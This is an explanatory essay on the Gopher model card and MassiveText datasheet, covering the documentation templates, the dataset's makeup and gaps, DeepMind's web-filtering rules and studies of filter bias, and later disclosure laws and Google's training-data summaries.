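# The Gopher Model Card and the MassiveText Datasheet

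## Gopher and the two documentation templates

Gopher is a large language model, a program that predicts and generates text. DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, dated the model to December 2020 and described it publicly a year later. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. DeepMind released neither the model nor MassiveText, the collection of text used to train it, but published a long paper on both, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). The paper includes two tables in formats that other researchers had devised. One is a datasheet for MassiveText, which answers standard questions about how a dataset was made and what it contains. The other is a model card for Gopher, a short structured document on a trained model's uses, test results and risks.

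### The paper in outline

Rae and colleagues trained six models of the same general design. The smallest has 44 million parameters, the largest is Gopher, and the other four have between 117 million and 7.1 billion. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), about an eighth of MassiveText. Because all six trained on the same mixture for the same number of tokens, the researchers could attribute differences between them to scale.

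They then tested the models on up to 152 tasks. Of these, 62 came from BIG-bench, a set of puzzles and problems contributed by many researchers, and 57 from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in academic and professional subjects. Published results from other language models were available for 124 of the tasks, and Gopher beat the best of them on 100. On MMLU it averaged 60%, against 43.9% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, and an estimated 89.8% for human experts. Size helped most with knowledge, for instance in medicine and the humanities, and much less with mathematics and logic. On 16 tasks, Gopher did no better than the best of the smaller models in its family.

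The datasheet is Table A3 in Appendix A.5, at the end of a long account of MassiveText. The model card follows directly as Table A4 in Appendix B. Together they fill about seven of the paper's more than one hundred pages. Rae and colleagues credit both to Sebastian Borgeaud, Lisa Anne Hendricks and Laura Weidinger. Borgeaud had also helped build the dataset and design the model, and Hendricks had helped coordinate the analysis of the model's behaviour.

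### Why the text needs documenting

A language model learns by guessing what comes next. Software first cuts a text into a sequence of tokens, X₁ to Xₙ. The model then treats the probability of the whole sequence as a product of single steps:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model learns grammar, facts, habits of phrasing and the writers' prejudices from 300 billion tokens of text, without anyone writing them in by hand.

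Gopher's output can look odd to a user who expects answers. When the researchers gave it only the question "What am I thinking?", it continued once with a first-person story about lying awake after midnight and another time with what looked like a blog post about films. Gopher had learned to continue text, and web pages contain plenty of text like this. The mix of training text also matters. Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with earlier models at predicting 19 kinds of text and found it ahead on 11, above all on books and articles. They suggest this may be because books made up 27% of its training data, against 16% for GPT-3.

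A reader cannot recover any of this from the model's 280 billion parameters, and nobody can read 10.5 terabytes of text. To learn about the training text, outsiders therefore rely heavily on what its makers write down.

### The datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard way of documenting datasets, which machine learning then lacked. It borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. An engineer needs to know how a capacitor differs from the textbook ideal, since a small difference can disrupt the whole circuit. A flaw in a dataset can likewise spread through any system trained on it.

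The analogy between datasheets for text and datasheets for electronic parts is loose. In a revised version of their paper, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) point out that electronic datasheets complement international standards, which thousands of experts maintain and which specify how to test a part. There is no comparable set of tests for checking the answers in a datasheet for text.

The template has seven groups of questions, which follow the life of a dataset:

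| Group | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Purpose, makers and funders |
| Composition | What the items are and how many; errors and duplicates; confidential or offensive material; whether a reader could identify individuals |
| Collection process | Methods, dates and people involved; ethical review; notice to the people concerned, and their consent |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What the makers removed or changed; whether the raw data and the software remain available |
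| Uses | Past uses, suitable and unsuitable tasks, foreseeable harms |
| Distribution | Who receives the dataset, when and under what licence |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, corrects it and keeps older versions |

Gebru and colleagues intended datasheets for both the people who make a dataset and the people who use it. For the makers, the main purpose is to prompt reflection, so they should read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. Gebru and colleagues therefore did not want software to fill in the datasheet, even though that would be convenient. Users need enough information to judge whether the dataset suits their task.

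Gebru and colleagues tested early questions by writing datasheets for two well-known datasets, one of faces and one of film reviews, and then gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions grouped under their own heading, so Gebru and colleagues spread these among the other groups. After consulting lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones that bear on it. They reworded questions to discourage a plain yes or no, often by adding a request for a description, but DeepMind still answered several of the questions with only "No".

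Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that datasheets have limits. Dataset makers cannot foresee every use, and to find bias they often need demographic details that they do not have and perhaps should not collect. A datasheet also takes time to write, and it may expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. In the 2020 version, they added that datasheets are not meant as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition". The final text of December 2021 omits that sentence but does not present a datasheet as proof. Readers still have to treat it as a statement by the people who made the dataset.

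### The model card

The companion format, the model card, came from a group of mostly Google researchers that included Gebru. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that a one- to two-page record accompany every released model. The record has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are the conditions under which performance may vary, such as the age or sex of the people in a photograph, the camera, or the light.

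The template puts most of its emphasis on quantitative analyses. Mitchell and colleagues want disaggregated results, meaning separate figures for each group of people or condition instead of a single average. They also want figures for combinations of groups, and they illustrate why with a lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired, as secretaries, were white, and the Black workers it hired, for the factory, were men. The problem did not show in separate totals for sex and race. Figures for smaller groups are less certain, so the template calls for confidence intervals, ranges that show how far a figure might be off through chance, wherever a developer can provide them.

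Mitchell and colleagues wrote two example cards. The first covers a program that detects smiles in photographs, and it reports that the program wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than other groups. The second covers the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, a service that scores comments for rude or disrespectful language likely to make someone leave a discussion. An early version of the classifier performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did much better. DeepMind later used the same service to score Gopher's output.

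Ideally a model card would describe the training data as fully as the test data, but Mitchell and colleagues accepted that training data may be proprietary. In that case they asked for basic details of how groups are distributed in the data, plus anything else that might reveal likely biases. Their own toxicity card lists its training data as proprietary and adds only a sentence or so on where the comments came from and how people labelled them. They conceded that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)", and they did not expect standards strict enough to prevent misleading cards any time soon. They recommended using other checks alongside model cards, including third-party audits.

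Both examples in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" are classifiers that do one job, so it is fairly clear which groups and errors to measure. Gopher, by contrast, can classify, translate, answer questions or hold a conversation. When Rae and colleagues cite the two templates, they point out that what counts as safe depends on the application, since a chatbot should avoid toxic language while a translator may have to reproduce it faithfully. They conclude that developers can often deal with harms better in a particular application than during training, and they mention the cards' entries on intended and unsuitable uses in support. Readers of a general model's card therefore have to rely on the entry on use for much of the information that disaggregated error rates provide about a smile detector.

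### Documenting something unreleased

Both formats mainly help outsiders decide whether to use a model or dataset. Mitchell and colleagues wrote for people who release models. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge in the final text of their proposal that some of their questions are "less relevant for product teams creating internal datasets for training proprietary models". DeepMind's case was close to this, and outside readers of its two tables had no decision to make about using Gopher or MassiveText. The datasheet states that MassiveText will not be given to third parties. The model card lists DeepMind researchers as the primary users and states that the company will not make Gopher public. Kahn (2021) also reported, in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*, that the company had no plans to commercialise the model.

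A second DeepMind project trained its models on MassiveText, so the datasheet had potential readers inside the company. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset makers to answer the distribution questions even before sharing a dataset within their own organisation. There is some evidence that such readers benefit. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd asked engineers to think aloud while they worked with unfamiliar training data. Those who had a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those who did not. The experiment did not test whether writing a datasheet makes dataset makers more reflective, which is the benefit Gebru and colleagues hoped for most.

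None of this requires publication, since a company can circulate a datasheet among its staff. The case for publishing rests on readers who will never use the model. Gebru and colleagues list policymakers, consumer advocates and the people whose data a dataset includes, and they count any text written by people as data relating to people. For MassiveText, that includes everyone whose web page, book or code DeepMind collected. Mitchell and colleagues add that people affected by a model could use a card to seek remedies. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), which DeepMind published on the same day as the Gopher paper, says that documenting a model's failures shows how it might cause harm later and where research on prevention should concentrate.

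These readers are also the least able to check what they read. People can check a released model's card by rerunning the tests, and a public dataset's datasheet by opening the files, but they can do neither with Gopher and MassiveText. The warnings about proof and integrity therefore apply more strongly here than in the cases the templates' designers wrote them for. DeepMind was not selling Gopher, which removes one motive for flattery, but it still had a reputation to protect.

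Later rules only partly settle what a developer must tell the public about a model it does not release. California's SB 53, a state law on the most capable models, requires developers to publish a report on a model's intended uses and restrictions before deploying it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a model card can meet this requirement, which it ties to the model's release. For internal use, the law instead requires developers to assess catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act exempts some models that a company uses purely for its own processes, but not those with "systemic risk", according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The recital also excludes models used solely for research before they reach the market, which is the exemption closest to Gopher's case.

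Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found no standard procedure for reporting on models used inside AI companies. They wrote sample questions on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and proposed that developers publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence. That would provide the independent check that Gopher's documents lack. But their questions do not cover the contents of the training text, which are the subject of a datasheet.

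A closer successor to DeepMind's decision came in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model's *System Card* (2026), a document similar to a model card but much longer, runs to over 240 pages. It was Anthropic's first for a model not made generally available, and the company explained that it wanted to learn from the model while preparing later ones for release. Unlike Gopher's card, the document had some outside users with a practical need for it, because Anthropic gave selected partners access to the model for defensive security work.

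A datasheet can also help people who will never see the data build their own. In the 2020 version, Gebru and colleagues claimed that researchers could use a datasheet to "reconstruct the dataset" without access to it. In the final version, they claimed only that researchers may be able to create alternatives with similar characteristics. Even this requires the dataset's maker to record where the material came from, what share each source supplied, and the rules for what was kept.

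## What the MassiveText datasheet says and omits

DeepMind is most exact about how much of MassiveText came from each source. The datasheet gives no figures itself but refers readers to a table earlier in the paper.

### The makeup of MassiveText

| Part | Size on disk | Documents | Tokens | Sampling proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages that DeepMind collected) | 1.9 TB | 604 million | 506 billion | 48% |
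| Books | 2.1 TB | 4 million | 560 billion | 27% |
| C4 (an older public collection of filtered web text) | 0.75 TB | 361 million | 182 billion | 10% |
| News | 2.7 TB | 1.1 billion | 676 billion | 10% |
| GitHub (computer code) | 3.1 TB | 142 million | 422 billion | 3% |
| Wikipedia | 0.001 TB | 6 million | 4 billion | 2% |

A part's sampling proportion is the share of training text drawn from it, regardless of the part's size. Gopher trained on 300 billion tokens, and Wikipedia's 2% share came to 6 billion. The Wikipedia part holds only 4 billion tokens, so Gopher trained on it about one and a half times over. News is the largest part by tokens but supplied only 30 billion, so Gopher trained on less than a twentieth of it.

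Rae and colleagues fixed two of the proportions in advance: Wikipedia at 2%, so that the model would train on all of it, and code at 3%, because they wanted some code in a mostly prose dataset. They then tried seven ways of dividing the other 95% and measured how well the resulting models predicted four sets of test text. More books helped with LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of passages from novels, and more C4 helped with held-out text from C4. They chose 50% MassiveWeb, 30% books, 10% C4 and 10% news, which did well on all four sets. Scaling these shares to 95% of the total makes books 28.5%, but the table lists 27%. Most likely, someone lowered the figure so that the rounded column would add up to 100.

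Rae and colleagues write that MassiveText contains 2.35 billion documents, but the document counts in their table add up to about 2.2 billion, and rounding cannot explain the gap. The token counts add up to 2.35 trillion, so they probably meant to write "2.35 trillion tokens".

Two of the disk sizes also look wrong. According to the appendix, a token of Wikipedia text averages 4.18 bytes, so four billion tokens should fill about 17 gigabytes, but the table lists 1 gigabyte. GitHub's 422 billion tokens, at 2.07 bytes each, should fill roughly 0.9 terabytes, but the table lists 3.1. The sizes of the other four parts roughly match their token counts. DeepMind may have measured the code before discarding some of it, but the paper does not explain the difference. If the GitHub figure is too high, the total of 10.5 terabytes is also overstated, by about two terabytes. None of this affects the mix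 of text used to train Gopher, which depends on the sampling proportions.

### What DeepMind answers

DeepMind says it built MassiveText for pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. It also says that it wanted more control over the contents, and that earlier collections had used a quality classifier, which could erase some dialects and writing styles.

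The datasheet's answers on composition are mostly short. Every item is a text document without labels. DeepMind removed duplicate documents but warns that many sentences and paragraphs still appear more than once. It also expects the collection to contain offensive and threatening text, which it chose not to remove.

DeepMind gives dates for four of the six parts of MassiveText. It collected MassiveWeb and the GitHub code in November 2020, used a copy of Wikipedia from October 2020, and included books from 1500 to 2008. It gives no dates for C4 or the news articles. The missing news dates matter more, because they would show which events Gopher's training data could include news reports of from the time.

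DeepMind kept code only if it was under one of eight permissive licences, which allow reuse with light conditions or none: Apache 2.0, MIT, two versions of BSD, Unlicense, CC0, ISC and Artistic 2.0. The datasheet gives no other information about legal rights, even for the books, news articles and web pages, which together with C4 supplied 95% of the training text.

DeepMind considers MassiveText suitable for many language tasks and names one unsuitable use, training multilingual models, because the text is almost all English. The datasheet also includes a question about whether anything in the dataset might affect future uses. Gebru and colleagues' version of this question prompts dataset makers to consider stereotyping, unfair treatment and legal risk, but DeepMind's answer discusses only the dataset's age. DeepMind writes that a fixed collection will grow stale as language and norms change,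 though a fresh one would be relatively cheap to collect. The books in MassiveText were already twelve years out of date, since none is from after 2008.

DeepMind shortened most of the questions and dropped their follow-ups, so the datasheet leaves out some information. Gebru and colleagues ask whether a dataset is a sample, what larger set it comes from, and whether it represents that set. DeepMind replies only that MassiveText is "a (random) sample from a larger set", without naming the larger set or saying whether MassiveText represents it. The web pages in MassiveText first passed a series of filters, so they are not a random sample of the web. Neither the datasheet nor the appendix explains how DeepMind originally found the pages.

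### The unanswered half

The version of the template from January 2020 contains 60 prompts, and DeepMind's datasheet covers 30 of them.

| Group | Prompts in template | Covered by DeepMind | Subjects left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 4 | 4 | None |
| Composition | 17 | 12 | Whether the data relates to people; groups within it; identifiable individuals; sensitive data |
| Collection process | 14 | 6 | Cost; whether the data came directly from people; notice; consent; withdrawal of consent; impact assessment |
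| Preprocessing | 4 | 2 | Whether DeepMind kept the unprocessed data |
| Uses | 6 | 5 | None |
| Distribution | 7 | 1 | Method; date; licence; restrictions set by third parties; export controls |
| Maintenance | 8 | 0 | Everything |

Seven of the 60 prompts only invite further comments. Without those, the count is 29 of 53. The 29 include a question about funding that DeepMind printed but did not answer, though there is little doubt who the funder was. DeepMind's wording of that question differs from the January 2020 text, so the company may have used another version, which could change the count slightly.

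Some of the omissions are reasonable. Gebru and colleagues tell dataset makers to skip questions that do not apply, and a company that will not share a dataset has no release date or licence to report. Omitting third-party restrictions is harder to justify, because a publisher's terms may bind DeepMind even if it never shares the text. DeepMind's own researchers could also have used answers to the maintenance questions, such as whom to contact about an error and whether anyone would correct it.

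The omissions about people are harder to defend. DeepMind left out all ten questions about people under composition and collection, and an eleventh, under maintenance, on how long the makers may keep personal data. Gebru and colleagues had spread such questions through the template to make them harder to skip. The composition and collection sets each open by asking whether the dataset relates to people, and only those who answer no may skip the rest. DeepMind left out that question too, so it never claimed that MassiveText has nothing to do with people. That claim would have been difficult to make because the dataset includes news articles and social media posts.

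Truthful answers on notice and consent would probably have been brief. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that people who assemble a dataset from websites often have no way to request consent. However, DeepMind could have carried out an impact assessment without contacting anyone.

DeepMind answered "No" to the question about whether an ethical review took place. The template requires details only if there was a review, so readers do not learn whether the researchers thought one was unnecessary or never considered it.

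DeepMind also answers "No" when asked whether the dataset contains anything confidential, but its model card says the training data probably includes personal information. These statements can both strictly be true. The template's examples of confidential data are private communications and material protected by legal privilege or medical confidentiality, while someone's name and home town on a public web page are personal but not confidential. The more serious problem is that DeepMind could not have known the answer was "No". Leaked emails and medical details sometimes appear on public websites, and nobody read all 2.35 trillion tokens to check for them. DeepMind also left out the template's question on sensitive data, where it would naturally have disclosed the personal information.

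### Unnamed books and news

DeepMind describes its material as "raw text available publicly" and names Wikipedia, GitHub and C4 as sources, but it does not name the source of the 4 million books or the 1.1 billion news documents. For the web pages, the appendix charts the 20 sites that supplied the most text, and four of the top six are academic or scientific. There is no such chart for books or news, which made up 37% of the training text.

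DeepMind also writes in the datasheet that it removed near-identical documents, without mentioning the exception for Wikipedia and GitHub that it gives in a footnote in the appendix. The GitHub part may therefore contain duplicate code files. This probably had little effect on Gopher, since code was 3% of its training data, but a colleague who wanted to train a model mainly on code would have needed to know.

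OpenAI had been no more open about the books it used to train GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that presented the model, lists five sources: a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (60% of the training mix); pages that Reddit users had linked to (22%); two collections of books (8% each); and Wikipedia (3%). It describes the books only as two collections from the internet, "Books1" and "Books2". OpenAI published no datasheet, though its online repository for GPT-3 breaks the text down by language. Its account is better than DeepMind's in two ways. It names the archive behind most of its web pages and gives the years covered (2016 to 2019), and it lists how many times GPT-3 was trained on each source (3.4 times for Wikipedia).

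EleutherAI, a group of volunteers with no funding, disclosed far more about the Pile, its public collection of 825 gibibytes (about 886 gigabytes) of text from 22 sources. In *Datasheet for the Pile*, published a month after the Gopher paper, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) answer many of the questions separately for each source. They list 196,640 books in a part called Books3 and trace them to a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Another 17,868 came from the self-publishing site Smashwords. Asked whether the samples are representative, a question DeepMind answered in one line, they reply that they have "no idea". They acknowledge that any part could contain personal information, since nobody can search so much text.

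The Pile's datasheet also has faults. Biderman and colleagues left the placeholder "[date]" in two places, and they do not know how some of the film subtitles reached the archive they used. But they invite corrections, and anyone could download the Pile and check. Because the datasheet named Books3, authors and publishers also knew where to look for their own books. DeepMind's readers cannot check MassiveText in these ways, and DeepMind had a reason to prevent it, since a company has more to lose in court than a volunteer group.

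DeepMind later used MassiveText to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) describe the training in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They changed the proportions slightly, raising books to 30% and code to 4% and lowering MassiveWeb to 45% and Wikipedia to 1%. Because Chinchilla was trained on far more tokens than Gopher, its training still covered Wikipedia about three and a half times, more than twice as often as Gopher's. Readers could not have learned this from a datasheet for the collection alone. Hoffmann and colleagues printed a new table of proportions.

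### What Google discloses now

DeepMind is now Google DeepMind, and its model cards describe training data in a few lines. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash* card (2025) lists web documents, code, images, audio and video for the first stage of training, and instructions with model responses and records of human preferences for the second. The cards often refer readers to other documents. For training data, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), in which the company had promised more information about training data than in earlier cards. Three weeks after the Gemini 3 Pro card was published, Open Future's opinion piece *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) still called the descriptions by Google and OpenAI very brief and complained that neither company had published the summary that EU law requires.

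The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to summarise their training content on an official form. The form is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Google's first version for the Gemini 3 Pro family is dated 2 July 2026, eight months after the model went on sale in the EU and a month before enforcement began. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers some of the same ground as the MassiveText datasheet:

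| Question | DeepMind on MassiveText, 2021 | Google on Gemini 3 Pro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much data? | Documents and tokens for each part | A choice of three broad size bands for each medium |
| What share from each source? | Exact percentages | No answer |
| Which sources? | Three of six named | No public dataset or website named; user chats with Gemini Apps given as an example |
| When collected? | Dates for four of six parts | A cut-off of January 2025 |
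| What did the makers remove? | Detailed rules | General mention of duplicates, low-quality text and harmful content |
| Did people consent? | No answer | For users of Google's products, where the law requires it |
| Can owners object? | No answer | Websites can opt out of Gemini training |

The size bands show how little detail the form requires. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so MassiveText would fall in the same band as a collection two thousand times smaller. In the field for a list of large public datasets, Google writes that they cover "various sectors such as educational, government, legal, and research". Its answer about the most relevant website names is similarly general.

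Google does, however, disclose more about people than DeepMind did. It acknowledges training on users' chats and describes a control called Google-Extended that lets publishers keep their pages out of Gemini's training. According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google also told researchers there that it notifies people through a link to its privacy policy when they open an account. These answers deal with notice and consent for Google's own customers, but someone who is merely mentioned on another person's website gets neither.

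The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries from A+ to F. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives Gemini 3 Pro a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, and gives Apertus, a Swiss model, an A and an A+. *Gemma 4* (2026), the lab's detailed review of Google's summary for its Gemma 4 models, gives the part on public datasets 7% for transparency. That summary differs little from the Gemini one. The lab also lists 14 Google models as lacking a summary. That count may be slightly too high, because one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is named in the summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

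California has a similar law, AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. Davis+Gilbert's *California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* (2026) explains that developers must post a summary of their datasets' sources and owners, the number of data points, the collection period and any cleaning. They must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. DeepMind left a question similar to the one about personal information out of its datasheet. The law does not set a specific penalty. According to Davis+Gilbert, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all posted their documentation by the deadline, in varying detail. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary and expects smaller developers to copy the large ones' approach. Systems used only within a company's own corporate group are exempt, so a developer that kept a model to itself,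 as DeepMind kept Gopher, would not have to post anything.

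## How the training text was filtered, and why

Rae and colleagues considered most text on the web too low in quality to train on. Software generates much of it, people write some of it only for search engines, and many social media posts make little sense out of context. They put MassiveWeb through six stages of filtering. For the other parts of MassiveText, they skipped three of those stages and the check for explicit pages. The datasheet outlines the process in a few sentences, and the appendix gives the thresholds.

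### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a village bakery has an English web page with four lines of introduction and a list of ten loaves. Each loaf has a bulleted line with its price, followed by a line that reads "Order now".

DeepMind first removed non-English pages and pages that Google's SafeSearch had flagged as sexually explicit. The bakery's page passes both checks. A program then extracts the text. Web pages store text in nested blocks, and the researchers had noticed that the main text of a good page tends to sit in groups of blocks at the same level. The program finds these groups and converts them to plain text, keeping line breaks, indentation and bullets. The bakery's page now has 24 lines and 120 words.

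Next come the heuristic filters, which are fixed rules about a page's form, and a set of limits on repetition. These are the main ones:

| Measure | Limit | Bakery page |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 50 to 100,000 | 120 |
| Average word length | 3 to 10 characters | 4.6 |
| Hash symbols per word | At most 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Lines starting with a bullet | At most 90% | 42% |
| Lines ending in an ellipsis | At most 30% | 8% |
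| Words containing a letter | At least 80% | 92% |
| Different words from the list *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* | At least 2 | 3 |
| Repeated lines | At most 30% | 42% |
| Characters in repeated lines | At most 20% | About 14% |
| Characters in the commonest two-word phrase | At most 20% | About 14% |

The page fails because "Order now" accounts for 10 of its 24 lines. DeepMind would discard the whole page, including the introduction. With a single order button at the end, the page would have 15 lines and 102 words, and it would pass. The limits are stricter for longer phrases. Repeated runs of five words may make up at most 15% of a page's characters, and repeated runs of ten words at most 10%. Rae and colleagues filtered out repetitive pages because they associated repetition with uninformative text and suspected that it partly caused language models' tendency to repeat themselves.

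DeepMind then searched the shortened pages for near-duplicates. It compared pages by the Jaccard similarity of their 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive words), which is the number of distinct runs that both pages contain divided by the number found in either. If the similarity of two pages exceeded 0.8, DeepMind deleted one of them at random. Comparing every pair in full would have taken too long, so it used MinHash, an algorithm that estimates the similarity from short numerical fingerprints.

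A page of 102 words has 90 such runs. If another site copies the bakery's page and changes one word in the middle, 13 runs differ and 77 still match. The similarity is 77 / (90 + 90 − 77), or about 0.75, so both copies stay. Changing one word in the middle leaves the similarity above 0.8 only on pages of 130 words or more, so the rule works better on long articles than on short notices.

Finally, DeepMind used the same measure and threshold to remove pages that were too similar to documents in four of its test sets. Otherwise, Gopher could have scored well on text it had already seen. This filter could not cover tests that appeared after training, such as the Pile, and Rae and colleagues warn that MassiveText may contain some text from those tests.

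To test whether the processing stages helped, the researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 5-gigabyte versions of MassiveWeb with progressively more filtering, then measured how well the models predicted three sets of test text. The heuristic filters greatly improved predictions compared with the raw extracted text, and removing duplicates brought a further substantial improvement. The researchers think the small samples understate the benefit of removing duplicates, since larger collections contain more of them. The model trained on fully processed text also did better than models trained on C4 and on OpenWebText, a public collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to.

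The experiment does not show what SafeSearch contributed, because SafeSearch was applied before text extraction and the raw text had presumably already passed it. The prediction scores on three test sets also do not show whose writing the filters removed.

### SafeSearch instead of a blocklist

A common way to remove explicit pages is to discard any page containing a word on a blocklist. DeepMind rejected this method because of evidence in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, by Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021). They had studied C4, whose makers used a blocklist originally meant to keep certain words out of a search engine's suggestions.

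Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. They used a statistical model to assign each page to a variety of English:

| Variety of English | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The statistical model was trained on tweets and may be inaccurate on web pages, but it would have to be badly wrong to produce a gap this large. The researchers also sorted by topic 100,000 pages that the blocklist had removed. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups, while other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Words for sexual orientations were more likely to appear on removed pages than words for racial and ethnic groups. In a small sample read by hand, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not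 sexual.

Later work found a similar imbalance for women. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran several filters over recent web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women, compared with 2.3% for Western men.

These studies give DeepMind good reason to avoid a blocklist, but they did not test SafeSearch, which DeepMind used instead. SafeSearch could also mistake sexual health advice or a gay community site for pornography. Rae and colleagues say only that it uses "various web signals", and they report no error rates for it, overall or for pages about minority groups.

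A tenth of Gopher's training text came from C4 and had passed through the blocklist filter that DeepMind cites as harmful. C4 has 365 million documents with the blocklist applied and 395 million without it. MassiveText's copy has 361 million, which fits the filtered version after DeepMind removed duplicates and documents that matched test data. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), who worked at DeepMind and several of whom also worked on Gopher, confirm in a footnote to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that C4 had been filtered with a keyword list.

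The remaining 42% of the text (books, news, code and Wikipedia) did not go through SafeSearch or, as far as the paper shows, any other check for explicit material. The datasheet correctly describes the adult-content filter as part of the processing of MassiveWeb, but the model card states that "sexually explicit content is filtered out" without limiting the claim to MassiveWeb. That is almost certainly wrong, because the collection includes four million books, some of which will be novels with explicit scenes.

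### Fixed rules instead of a quality classifier

OpenAI chose web pages for GPT-3 with a quality classifier trained to distinguish between random web pages and a reference set of books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. OpenAI favoured pages that resembled the reference set. DeepMind avoided this kind of filter for fear of losing dialects. It also considered ranking pages by the probability an existing language model assigned them, but decided against it because of the cost, the risk of bias, and the tendency of models to assign high probability to repetitive text.

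A month after the Gopher paper, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) published a test of this kind of filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* They rebuilt the GPT-3 classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas, scored higher. Each effect was modest. Average scores were one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. School and area characteristics together explained about 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

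Subject matter had a much larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The classifier also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites, and it rated prize-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction. The scores reflected how closely text resembled the classifier's reference set, which is a poor substitute for quality. The study supports DeepMind's general worry about whose writing survives filtering, although Gururangan and colleagues measured wealth and place rather than dialect.

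DeepMind's own rules also favour some writers over others. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, collected 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creators, and tested ten filters on another page from each site. One of the ten was a set of 19 rules from the Gopher paper. It removed about 28% of pages overall, but the rate varied widely:

| Type of website | Pages removed by the Gopher rules |
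|---|---|
| Counsellors | 16% |
| Law | 19% |
| Northern Europe | 26% |
| Eastern Asia | 31% |
| Online shops | 40% |
| Jewellery designers | 42% |
| Fashion | 47% |

The differences between regions are much smaller than those between subjects. Businesses' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive than individuals' pages and to contain fewer of the eight required words, and many rely on pictures. The invented bakery's page is typical of those the rules remove.

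Filters that imitate GPT-3's seem to discriminate more sharply between occupations than the Gopher rules do. When Lucy and colleagues used one to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, home inspectors lost 33% of theirs, over three times the average. The Gopher rules removed jewellery designers' pages at about one and a half times the average rate. The comparison is rough, because these ratios can be larger when a filter removes fewer pages overall. But the researchers also found that five model-based filters, including the imitation of GPT-3's, gave slightly lower scores to people in less prestigious occupations.

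DeepMind's choice looks sensible on this evidence, with two reservations. Lucy and colleagues did not measure race, gender or dialect, so they could not test DeepMind's specific fear. The harm also depends on which groups you compare. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's experiment, a classifier that used Wikipedia as its reference set removed more mentions of Western men (15.1%) than of Western women (12.7%).

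The check for English was another possible source of bias, and Rae and colleagues do not name the program they used for it. Even after allowing for subject matter, Lucy and colleagues found that common programs for this task tend to give low scores to English pages from Asia. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some pages mixed languages, and others contained names that the program did not recognise as English.

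### Keeping toxic text

DeepMind kept racist, insulting and otherwise toxic text because a model needs training on such text to recognise it, and because removing it can introduce bias against marginalised groups. Rae and colleagues also argue that mistakes made before training are slow to correct, since developers rarely retrain a large model, while adjustments after training are quick. They acknowledge that this argument holds only if the later adjustments work.

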